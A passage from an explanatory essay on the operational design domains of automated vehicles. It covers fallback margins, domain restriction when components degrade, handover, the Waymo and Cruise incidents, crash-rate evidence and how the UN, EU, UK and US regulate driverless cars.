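The alarm has to come earlier still if the car takes time to respond. Suppose visibility falls by 10 metres every second as the car drives into a fog bank, and $\tau$ seconds pass between the alarm and full braking. For the car to have 77 metres of visibility when full braking starts, the alarm must sound when visibility is $77 + 10\tau$ metres, or 97 metres if the delay is two seconds.

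The same reasoning applies to any ODD. Let $O$ be the set of states that the ODD allows, where a state includes both the car's own motion and the conditions around it. Let $F$ be the set of states from which a safe fallback exists, meaning that the car can reach a minimal risk condition safely whatever its surroundings do within the environment model. If conditions change gradually, the car can leave $O$ only by crossing its boundary $\partial O$. The maker therefore has to show that

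$$\partial O \subseteq F.$$

In the fog example, the state (88 km/h, 60 m) is in $F$, but (100 km/h, 60 m) is not. An ODD that allowed any speed up to 100 km/h and any visibility above 60 metres would fail the condition. The maker could fix this by lowering the speed limit, raising the minimum visibility or making one limit depend on the other.

With a delay of $\tau$, the condition becomes stricter. Every state that the car could reach within $\tau$ seconds of the boundary also has to be in $F$:

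$$\mathrm{Reach}_\tau(\partial O) \subseteq F.$$

An earlier alarm has the same effect as moving the boundary inwards.

The fallback also takes place partly outside the ODD. A car that starts to brake when rain begins will finish braking on a wet road. If wet asphalt limits braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 96 metres to stop from 100 km/h instead of 77. The proof of the fallback must therefore cover conditions just beyond the ODD, even though the proof of ordinary driving does not have to. Brettin and colleagues note that the SAE taxonomy allows brief operation outside the ODD after a sudden change, such as bad weather or obscured lane markings.

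### Shrinking the domain when parts fail

A car can also leave its ODD because the car itself has changed. *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain* (Colwell, Phan and colleagues, University of Waterloo, 2018) proposes that the permitted domain should shrink as components degrade, and calls the smaller domain a *restricted operational domain*.

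*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) describes an architecture in which health monitors check a car's components and report to a manager program, which works out how to restrict the car's operating domain. Another monitor checks whether the car is within the restricted domain. A supervisor then selects a mode of operation, such as an emergency manoeuvre.

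Suppose a fault cuts the sensors' range from 100 metres to 60. The car can continue at up to 88 km/h, by the same calculation as for fog. If the range falls to 30 metres, the limit is 62 km/h. If the ODD also required at least 80 km/h on a motorway, no speed would then be permitted there, and the car would have to leave the motorway or stop.

A fault can put the car outside the restricted domain without warning. If a fault cuts the car's view to 60 metres at 100 km/h, the car is already going too fast to stop within the distance it can see. It needs 77 metres to stop, but just before the fault it saw that the road was clear for 100 metres. It therefore has 23 metres, or about 0.8 seconds, in which to start braking, provided that nothing has since moved into the part of the lane it can no longer see. A maker who wants to rely on this margin has to keep the car's ordinary speed low enough to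 provide it while the sensors still work.

Colwell's thesis from the same year, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, reports a proof-of-concept implementation for the university's research vehicle. Later work developed the idea. Brettin and colleagues describe a proposal by Koopman and others to divide an ODD into many small parts, called µ-ODDs, and have the vehicle drive differently in each, such as more slowly on ice. *Supporting Safe Decision Making* argues that a car should also account for its reduced abilities in ordinary decisions, instead of leaving them to a separate fallback layer. According to *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), Jiang and colleagues (2024) linked ODD monitoring to degraded driving, and Aniculăesei and colleagues (2025) demonstrated a controlled transfer of decisions and control when the automation reaches its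 limits.

### When stopping creates the danger

Braking to a stop can cause a collision, although a stopped car has so far counted as safe. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) simulates a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes to a standstill with a human driver behind it. The car behind often ran into it, and collisions became more frequent as the following driver's reaction time increased. Even when the following driver reacted instantly and both vehicles braked fully, one combination of vehicles would have collided from 63 of the recorded starting positions.

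Suppose our car brakes at 5 m/s² from 100 km/h, and a driver one second behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The second car hits ours while going 27 km/h faster.

Braking more gently reduced rear-end collisions in the simulations, which measured no other kind of collision. At 2 m/s², the car would need 193 metres to stop from 100 km/h, which is too far if it is stopping because it can see only 60 metres ahead. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* cites a simpler finding by Lee and colleagues (2024) that both the timing of the manoeuvre and the way the car stops affect safety after a fault.

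By stopping, the car may create conditions that its environment model excludes. Passengers may get out and walk on the motorway, and other drivers may swerve into the next lane. If a hundred cars with the same ODD enter the same fog bank, they may all stop and become obstacles for one another. A model with only one automated car leaves out such group stops, though driverless taxis have already blocked streets.

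Brettin and colleagues count a stop as a minimal risk manoeuvre only if the car takes its surroundings into account and aims for a position that reduces the risk, such as the hard shoulder. The SAE taxonomy classifies an immediate stop in the lane as a *failure mitigation strategy*, which is separate from a minimal risk condition.

### Handing over to a human

A car can avoid some stops by handing control to a human, either in the car or at a remote station.

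| Response | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Handover to a driver in the car | A driver who is able to respond, and enough warning | The driver reacts late or not at all |
| Remote assistance, in which a human advises the ADS | A connection, and an ADS that can drive with advice | The connection fails where the ADS can't cope alone |
| Remote driving, in which a human steers and brakes from a distance | A fast and stable connection | The connection fails and nobody is driving |
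| Automatic stop | Sensors, brakes and software that work at the boundary | Another vehicle hits the car, or the stopped car blocks the road |

Regulators set minimum times for some handovers, and under the margin condition a longer handover requires an earlier alarm. If a driver needs ten seconds, the car in the fog example has to raise the alarm at a visibility of 177 metres instead of 97. It will therefore hand over more often in fog that never gets any thicker. The driver may be asleep, so the car must still be able to stop safely at the end of the ten seconds.

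A less obvious problem with remote help is that it can fail while the car is outside its ODD. Suppose an operator is guiding a car through roadworks that its ODD excludes, and the connection fails halfway. The ADS is then without help in a place it was not designed for. Brettin and colleagues call this an undefined state, in which the car might brake hard in front of a lorry or drive into a construction worker.

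One proposal is to allow remote operation only where the vehicle can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without a connection. This applies the margin condition to every point of the remote route, since the connection could fail at any of them. It removes the need to prove that the mobile network, which the operator can't control, will never fail. The network still affects how useful the service is. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) notes that gaps in coverage can break the domain of a remotely driven car into "ODD-Islands".

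A drawback of the proposal is that remote operation can no longer extend the ODD to every place that the ADS can't handle. The maker excluded roadworks because they were difficult, but somebody must still build a system that can stop safely among them. Brettin and colleagues expect this to be easier than building one that can drive through them. They suggest a dedicated system for the stopping manoeuvre, whereas in ISO 23793-1, the standard for such manoeuvres, it is a function of the ADS. They have illustrated the proposal with a worked example but have not yet tested it on a vehicle.

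In some places, no stop is safe. If smoke from a forest fire reduces visibility below the limit, a car that follows its rules may stop in the path of the fire. Brettin and colleagues accept that driving outside the domain may sometimes prevent more harm than it causes, for example during a natural disaster or when passengers are in immediate danger. Their definition still counts such driving as unsafe, and they leave open how to decide when to permit it.

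## Whether the boundary keeps out the interactions nobody modelled

Even a perfect monitor checks only the conditions that somebody wrote into the ODD. Incidents on public roads show that a car can also encounter interactions those conditions don't cover. For each incident, it helps to ask whether the vehicle was inside its declared domain, whether its designers had provided for the interaction, and whether a boundary stated beforehand could have excluded it.

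The incidents below involve two driverless taxi companies, Alphabet's Waymo and General Motors' Cruise, which has since stopped running taxis. Both relied mainly on testing, so no safety proof failed. The incidents are evidence about the last step of the strategy, which is to show that the description of the surroundings left out nothing important.

Waymo's domain is far wider than that of our restricted car. In California it includes freeways, city streets and rural roads at all speed limits, at all hours and in all rain and fog, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026). The only stated limits are the edge of the map and widespread snow or ice on the road. Waymo can also restrict its cars further at any time, for example at certain hours or around certain road features. So the state approves a wide boundary, and within it Waymo can set a narrower one that it can change from day to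 day.

### Conditions that change inside the boundary

Roadworks can close a freeway lane that was open an hour earlier. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the form manufacturers file with the American road safety agency when they recall vehicles, Waymo described 13 cases from April and May 2026 in which its cars drove into construction zones. Six happened in Phoenix, where cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. The other seven all happened on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area, where cars drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction.

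The Bay Area cars were inside their declared domain, which includes freeways and doesn't exclude roadworks. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Better perception would fix the first problem, but it wouldn't help a car that recognised the zone and still gave more priority to avoiding another hazard.

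Waymo restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix events and again after those in the Bay Area, and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made its remote staff better able to help. Its cars began returning to the freeways on 25 June.

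The problem came back in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car blog's account of a later recall filing, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. WOKV's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the DMV's finding that cars had entered a construction zone "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions". Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

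The DMV also cited a case with no cones or signs. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that a Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were carrying out a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, police drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. This can close a freeway within seconds, and no map could show it in advance.

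### Encounters governed by a rule

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars did stop, but some drove on while the bus was still signalling. Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its engineers had programmed the cars not to get in the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes moved off because its software determined that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

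The designers had provided for school buses, and each rule makes sense by itself. In simplified form, with $v$ as the car's speed, the two rules are

$$\text{bus signalling} \Rightarrow v = 0, \qquad \text{blocking a priority vehicle} \Rightarrow v > 0.$$

The two rules conflict only when both their conditions are true. Before the release, the prediction software apparently never treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, so the conflict stayed hidden. In contract terms, the planning software relied on an assumption about the prediction software that nobody had written down. A solver could have found the conflict, but only if somebody had given it both rules and checked whether their conditions could occur together.

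Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to this behaviour and no collisions. It finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025. A year later, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA opened a query into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. That is some evidence of improvement, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus without being cited.

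Some of the later incidents may have had a different cause. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, from the news aggregator Head Topics, describes a car that stopped behind a school bus in January 2026 and then drove on because a remote agent wrongly confirmed that no children were present. If the report is right, a correct rule in the car's software would not have been enough to keep the car stopped, because a human overrode it. The NTSB, the federal transport accident investigator, has yet to determine the cause of that month's incidents in Austin.

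A police officer's hand signals raise a similar difficulty. According to AutoSpies, an officer directing traffic waved a Waymo car to a stop on 8 May 2026. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. The officer's instruction still applied, but a model that contains only the positions and speeds of visible objects cannot represent such an instruction. Waymo issued a recall for this too, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo completed the update on 6 November.

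### A chain that somebody else started

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about six metres.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after some kinds of collision, so the car tried to pull over. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a crash.

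The car was inside its domain, on a city street where the state allowed it to drive at night. Its designers had planned for pedestrians, collisions and pulling over, but not for this sequence. The manoeuvre that made the woman's injuries worse was a safety measure, meant to move the car somewhere less dangerous. A proof that the car could always reach the kerb would not have helped, because the car should not have been trying to reach it.

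The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. One of its reasons was that Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its vehicles. The state relied on the company's reports to decide whether the cars could stay on the road, and no environment model for a car includes that relationship between regulator and company.

### Effects of the fleet itself

In December 2025 a fire cut the power to a large part of San Francisco. Head Topics reports that Waymo cars stalled at dead traffic lights and blocked streets, one emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes, and at least 63 cars had to be retrieved by hand. These details need confirmation from an official source. Waymo said at the time that its cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm. It said they crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that day, but a surge of these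 requests caused delays.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen even if each car behaves correctly. Suppose a city has 800 driverless cars, and during a power cut each moving car asks for help once every ten minutes. Twenty agents each need 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 40 a minute. The cars start by sending 80 requests a minute, and a queue forms. If $W$ cars are waiting, the queue stops growing when

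$$\frac{800 - W}{10} = 40,$$

that is, when $W = 400$. Half the fleet is then standing still, and each car waits ten minutes for an answer. A car that was alone in the city would have waited 30 seconds.

A contract that assumes an answer within 30 seconds would therefore hold in a trial with a few cars and fail with 800, even if the streets, weather and software were identical. Waymo's declared domain doesn't limit how many cars may be in one district, and the standard lists of attributes describe the traffic around one vehicle but not the whole fleet's demands on shared staff. In July 2026, NHTSA warned about driverless vehicles that obstruct emergency crews.

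### Boundaries that could have kept these interactions out

For each of these incidents, somebody could have stated a boundary that excluded it, but these boundaries differ greatly in how much they would have restricted the system's operation.

| Interaction | A boundary that would exclude it | Cost or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Planned freeway closure | No freeway section with scheduled works | The schedule must be complete and current |
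| Unplanned closure or traffic break | No freeways | The service loses all its freeway routes |
| Stopped school bus | No driving on bus routes at school hours | Buses stop on many residential streets |
| Officer directing traffic | No junction where an officer is on duty | The operator may not know where officers are |
| Pedestrian thrown into the lane | No roads that pedestrians use | A city taxi service becomes impossible |
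| Backlog during a power cut | A limit on cars per remote agent | Fewer cars on ordinary days, unless the operator can recall them in time |

Broad boundaries have an advantage over precise ones because they also keep out hazards that nobody has thought of. A ban on freeways keeps out roadworks, traffic breaks, wrong-way drivers and anything else that happens there, whereas a rule against scheduled works helps only if somebody has thought of roadworks. But a company that wants to run a taxi service will usually prefer the precise rule.

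The school bus violations show that knowing about a boundary isn't always enough. The Austin school district, which documented 19 violations, asked Waymo to stop operating at certain times. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask Waymo whether it had done so or planned to. According to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*, the district said that Waymo had refused to stop operating near schools, and Waymo gave no reason in its statement. By then Waymo knew about the interaction and had decided that a software fix was better than a narrower domain.

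### The systems-theoretic objection

Some safety engineers argue that problems like these will occur however carefully a developer draws the boundary. The best-known version of this argument is in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. She treats safety as a property of the whole system, so showing that each part works does not establish that the system is safe.

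One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999. As its legs unfolded, their sensors probably produced a brief signal, which was normal for that design. The software interpreted the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The sensors and the software each worked as designed, and the accident came from how they interacted.

Leveson describes a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller, which may be a program, a driver, a manager or a regulator, acts on something, receives feedback about it and has a model of it. Accidents happen when that model is wrong, when feedback is late or missing, or when two controllers give conflicting commands. The Cruise collision fits this description at two levels. The car had a wrong model of where the woman was, and the DMV at first had an incomplete account of what the car had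 done.

Applied to an ODD, the argument can be put precisely. Let $q$ be the values of the attributes that the ODD lists, such as road type and rainfall. Let $w$ be everything else that affects safety, such as whether an officer's instruction still applies or how many cars are waiting for a remote agent. Let $W(q)$ be the set of values that $w$ can take when the listed conditions are $q$. A domain $D$ is safe only if

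$$(q, w) \in \mathrm{Safe} \quad \text{for every } q \in D \text{ and every } w \in W(q).$$

The developer chooses $D$ but not $W(q)$, which depends on the world. Two junctions can have the same road type, light and weather, even though an officer has just told the car to wait at one of them. Any limits on the listed attributes will treat these junctions alike, so the developer can only exclude both or neither.

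Adding the officer to the list would deal with that case. Leveson's argument applies more widely, because the number of possible relations grows faster than the number of things. Thirty people, machines and organisations have 435 possible pairs and over four thousand possible groups of three. The Cruise collision involved at least three parties before the regulator became involved. Relations also change as people adapt. If pedestrians learn that driverless cars always give way, more of them may step into the road, and $W(q)$ will grow even if the streets and the weather stay the same.

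### How far restriction answers the objection

A narrower domain can make $W(q)$ smaller, but it cannot make it known. On its few named motorways, our restricted car would never meet a school bus letting children out or a junction with dead traffic lights, and it would be very unlikely to meet a pedestrian thrown across its lane. It could still meet roadworks, police traffic breaks and wrong-way drivers. By contrast, after November 2026 the suspension kept Waymo's cars away from freeway closures, but they still met school buses and pedestrians on city streets.

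The best reason to expect restriction to help against unknown interactions is that it excludes the places where they happen, so nobody has to list them first. The benefit depends on how much the domain leaves out, so a system allowed on all roads, at all hours and in nearly all weather benefits little.

A developer can also allow for behaviour without predicting it, by assuming the worst. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, according to NHTSA, and Waymo reported minor injuries. Nobody can predict which parked car hides a child, but a car could drive as if every one did. Suppose a child may appear three metres ahead, the car needs half a second to react and it brakes at 8 m/s². It can stop in time only if

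$$0.5v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 8} \le 3,$$

which gives a top speed of 4 m/s, or about 14 km/h. Head Topics puts the Waymo car's speed at around 17 mph, or 27 km/h. At that speed, the same car would need about 7.4 metres. The worst-case rule would protect the child, at the cost of crawling past every parked car near a school.

The car could make a similar assumption about hand signals, treating an instruction to stop as valid until an officer cancels it. But worst-case reasoning works only for variables that somebody has included in the model, and the worst cases can conflict. After a collision, for example, the car should stay still in case a person is under it, but move in case a lorry is approaching from behind. If it can't rule out either danger, no action is safe in both cases, and its designers have to decide which danger matters more.

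A developer can also tighten the domain quickly after each incident. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo used weather controls and map changes the same day to keep its cars away from fast roads at risk of flooding. The tighter domain gave protection that new software could not yet provide, as Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy more than two weeks later.

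The freeway incidents show the limits of learning this way. Waymo tightened the domain in April and again in May, then widened it in June after changing the software. By November similar incidents had led to a ban. Tightening stopped the incidents while it lasted, but Waymo needed good evidence before widening the domain again, and apparently didn't have enough. The approach also works only if the early incidents are mild and somebody notices them, whereas the first warning about Cruise's response to a collision was a serious injury.

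Leveson's objection therefore refutes the claim that staying inside a listed domain is enough for safety. Restriction is still useful, because a smaller domain contains fewer relations to analyse. It also makes her method for finding hazards more manageable, in which analysts go through each control loop and work out when each command would be dangerous. But the analysts have to draw the loops first, and they could leave out the queue for remote agents as easily as someone writing an ODD could.

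### What the crash record supports

Despite these incidents, driverless taxis have a good crash record within their service areas. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) reports that Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions than human drivers in four cities, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 87 to 99 per cent. Most of the team worked for Waymo, but outsiders can check much of the data because the company has to report its crashes to NHTSA.

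Insurance claims give a partly separate check. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), a team from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, studied liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. They found two bodily injury claims, where human drivers would have had about 26 (a 92 per cent reduction), and nine property damage claims, where human drivers would have had about 78 (an 88 per cent reduction). Unlike a plain count of crashes, claims also reflect who was at fault.

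The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, reportedly found in 2026 that driverless taxis had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. This figure is not directly comparable with the others, because a police-reportable crash can be much less serious than one that causes an injury. Any such percentage also depends on which human drivers are in the comparison. Crash rates differ between a dense city centre and a rural road, so a service that keeps to certain districts needs to be compared with human drivers in those districts.

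These results are good evidence that a company can restrict where and when a service operates, test it within those limits and achieve fewer crashes than human drivers. They can't show how much of the benefit comes from the restriction, because no comparable fleet has driven without it. The software, the sensors, the testing and the absence of drunk drivers may all contribute.

The crash record is weaker evidence that a company has thought of every important interaction. A crash count leaves out a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone, or one that delays an ambulance. It also leaves out all 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn of 2026. Waymo notes that its published comparison covers surface streets, so it could not have revealed problems on freeways.

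Even an interaction that causes crashes can be hard to detect in an average crash rate. Suppose human drivers have four crashes per million miles and driverless cars have 68 per cent fewer, or 1.28. If an interaction that nobody modelled then causes one more crash every ten million miles, the rate rises to 1.38, which is still about 65 per cent below the human rate. The company could report an excellent result while the interaction kept causing crashes.

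### How many miles a widened domain needs

A company could try to show that such interactions are rare by driving a long way without one. If events occur independently at a rate of $r$ per mile, the chance of seeing none in $n$ miles is $e^{-rn}$. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below $r$, the company needs this chance to be at most 5 per cent:

$$e^{-rn} \le 0.05 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad n \ge \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}.$$

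*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) applied this to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and found that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week in late 2025, according to NHTSA. At that pace, it would have needed more than two and a half years. Showing that its death rate was half the human rate would have taken twice as long.

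The miles count only for the conditions in which the fleet drove them, so a record on city streets, however good, doesn't show how the vehicles handle a freeway closure. Suppose a company that operates on city streets adds freeways to its domain, and then drives 100,000 of its two million weekly miles on them. It would need about 53 years to drive 275 million freeway miles.

Less serious events are more common, so testing a limit on their rate takes fewer miles. To show that its cars enter a closed lane less than once per million freeway miles, the company would need three million miles without an entry, or 30 weeks at the same invented pace. Waymo's freeway service ran for about 20 weeks between its return in June and the ban in November, so at that pace the company could not have finished the test even if no car had entered a closed lane.

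These figures are also too optimistic if events come in groups. Every car in a fleet runs similar software, so a closure that confuses one car may confuse the next. The 13 entries in the spring of 2026 happened on only three days. If events arrive in groups with an average size of $m$, the rate of groups is $r/m$, and the required distance becomes

$$n \ge \frac{3m}{r}.$$

With 13 events in three groups, $m$ is about 4.3. The company would then need 13 million miles instead of three million, and the demonstration would take two and a half years.

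The school bus incidents also support the argument by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that the count of miles must restart after a software change. Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, but the release that caused the problem reached most of the fleet only in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September.

Companies shorten the wait by testing difficult situations directly. Paoletto reports that Waymo's process for entering new cities includes trials on closed courses and phased testing on public roads. The same formula applies to encounters instead of miles, so 3,000 construction zones without an error would show a failure rate below one in 1,000. A test team can stage or simulate that many far sooner than a fleet would meet them, though the result holds only if the test zones resemble real ones. But the team can test only the situations it thinks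 of, and it may not think of a police traffic break.

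## What regulators require

A company that wants to run driverless vehicles usually has to declare an operational design domain (ODD) to a regulator. In the European Union, authorities test and approve a vehicle before anyone can sell it, while manufacturers in the United States certify their own (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2026 briefing by the law firm Sidley). Some American states also require permits. The table compares seven sets of rules.

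| Rules | Who writes the ODD | Who approves it | What the company must show about its edge | What happens when the ODD widens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 (automated driving) | Manufacturer | National approval authority | A fallback, argued for in a safety case | Proposed guidance asks for more evidence if traffic laws or behaviour differ |
| UN Regulation 157 (lane keeping) | Manufacturer, within fixed limits | National approval authority | At least ten seconds for a handover, then a stop | Going beyond the fixed limits requires a change to the regulation |
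| EU type approval | Manufacturer | Approval authority for the vehicle, member state for its use on the road | The ADS recognises and anticipates the boundary | New evidence, and any permission the member state requires |
| Germany | Manufacturer for the vehicle, its keeper for the area | Federal authority for the vehicle, usually a state authority for the area | The vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition by itself | The authority approves the new area |
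| United Kingdom | Company seeking authorisation | Secretary of State | The vehicle drives safely and legally in the stated places and circumstances | The Secretary of State varies the authorisation |
| California | Manufacturer | DMV, plus the utilities commission for taxi services | The vehicle cannot drive itself outside the ODD | The company applies to amend its permits |
| US federal law | Manufacturer, if it writes one | Nobody in advance | Nothing specific to ODDs | No approval, though a recall may follow |

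In every row, the company writes the first draft of the operating domain, which makes sense because it knows what its sensors can do. But it also has a commercial interest in a wide domain, so the second column, on approvals, matters more than the first.

China has a similar mandatory standard for automated driving systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, China published it on 30 July 2026, and it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

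### Approving a vehicle and approving a place

In the EU, approving a vehicle as safe is separate from deciding where it may drive. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that drive themselves within a predefined area, along a predefined route with a fixed start and end, or inside a predefined car park. Member states keep the right to regulate where these vehicles drive, and the regulation does not oblige them to predefine any areas, so a manufacturer could hold a valid approval and have nowhere to use it. A 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, added detailed technical specifications for automated parking.

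Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving makes the same division. The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle. The vehicle's keeper then applies for a defined operating area, and an authority, usually that of the federal state, decides whether those streets suit the vehicle. Officials can therefore consider local features, such as a junction with a hidden exit or a school beside the route, that an ODD listing only types of road would omit.

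The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also ties its test to places and circumstances. A vehicle passes if it can travel autonomously, "safely and legally", in the locations and circumstances its maker intends it for. The Act requires safety principles that aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and it makes an authorised company responsible for how the vehicle drives. In 2025 the government said it expected pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and the full system in the second half of 2027.

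In the United States, a presentation by NHTSA lists defining and restricting ODDs among the requirements that states may set. Federal safety standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights. A manufacturer whose vehicle meets them needs no federal permission to let it drive itself, whatever the road or weather. NHTSA collects crash reports, grants exemptions for vehicles without conventional controls, and can seek a recall if it finds a defect. The closed-lane and school bus recalls in the previous section came from this system.

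The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and aims to replace differing state rules with a federal framework, Sidley reports. If Congress removed the state permits without requiring federal approval, no US regulator would check an ODD before a company used it.

NHTSA is also preparing guidance on *behavioural competencies*, which are what an automated vehicle must be able to do, such as give way to an ambulance. A GlobalAutoRegs summary of NHTSA's plans lists further chapters on roadworks, emergency crews, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. These are close to the interactions that Waymo and Cruise had trouble with, and the usual lists of ODD attributes mostly omit them. The guidance would be voluntary, and NHTSA is taking comments on the topics until at least 31 July 2027.

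### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. There were two votes on identical rules because two international vehicle agreements have different members. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report, explains that countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a vehicle approved in one can be sold in the others without further checks. It adds that the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, has no such recognition.

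Regulation 185, the version for the 1958 agreement, was not yet law after the vote. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them do. AFP counts 62 members, so 13 would have to object to stop it, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote.

The United States voted for the other version but does not have to turn it into American law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country starts its own process and gives written notice if it decides it cannot incorporate the rules. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. One obstacle is that federal law requires American vehicle standards to be specific and objective, while the UN rules rely on a *safety case*, a structured argument,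 supported by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

According to Sidley's summary of the January 2026 UN draft, a manufacturer has to describe the ODD's geographic limits, types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. It also has to run an audited safety management system, store driving data and report safety problems after the vehicle goes on sale. The draft sets no numerical threshold for safe performance. One general requirement is that the driving behaviour of the ADS "shall not cause a collision". This resembles the promise that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recommend, but they define it with formulas for safe distances, while the draft leaves the manufacturer and the authority to work out what counts as causing a collision.

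How to check compliance is also partly unsettled. In September 2026 the UK pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no specific provision for assessing them, and that some assessments have no matching requirement, according to documents summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. Japan has asked how the rules should treat systems in which a single AI model does the whole driving task, because it is hard to see why such a model made a decision. A workshop on putting the rules into practice first met on 15 October.

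### Evidence about the edge

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane-keeping systems, goes into more detail about leaving an ODD. Its limits resemble those of our restricted car. According to MarkLines, which hosts a copy of the amended regulation, the system may operate only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited and a physical barrier separates oncoming traffic. The original text capped speed at 60 km/h, and an amendment in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. A manufacturer can set a narrower ODD. The definition quoted by DGITM (2022), the French transport ministry's infrastructure and transport directorate, refers to conditions "within the boundaries fixed by this regulation".

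When the system can no longer continue, it asks the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the system may begin its stopping manoeuvre no earlier than ten seconds after the request, except after a severe failure, and normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s². For an event that the system can foresee, such as the end of the permitted road, it must ask early enough to be stationary before it gets there. At a constant speed $v$ during the handover, the distance it needs is

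$$d = 10v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 4}.$$

This distance is 201 metres at 60 km/h and 524 metres at 130 km/h. A map can easily provide that much warning, but few cameras can see roadworks half a kilometre ahead, so for unplanned events the regulation instead requires the system to make its request when it detects the problem.

The system has to keep driving during those ten seconds. At 130 km/h, a car that drives into sudden heavy rain could travel 361 metres outside its ODD before it starts its stopping manoeuvre, although the regulation allows it to slow down earlier. The margin condition from the section on monitoring, $\mathrm{Reach}_\tau(\partial O) \subseteq F$, therefore applies with $\tau = 10$ seconds.

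The EU rules for driverless vehicles require the ADS to recognise the limits of its ODD and anticipate leaving it. The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, complained that the draft rules included no way to verify compliance with the provision on anticipatory behaviour. California's wording is among the strictest. It requires applicants to certify that their vehicles are designed to be *incapable* of driving themselves outside the declared ODD. Software can enforce this almost perfectly when the limits are drawn on a street map. But when the ODD excludes snow or flooding, the company is in effect certifying that its sensors and forecasts will not miss any, which nobody can promise.

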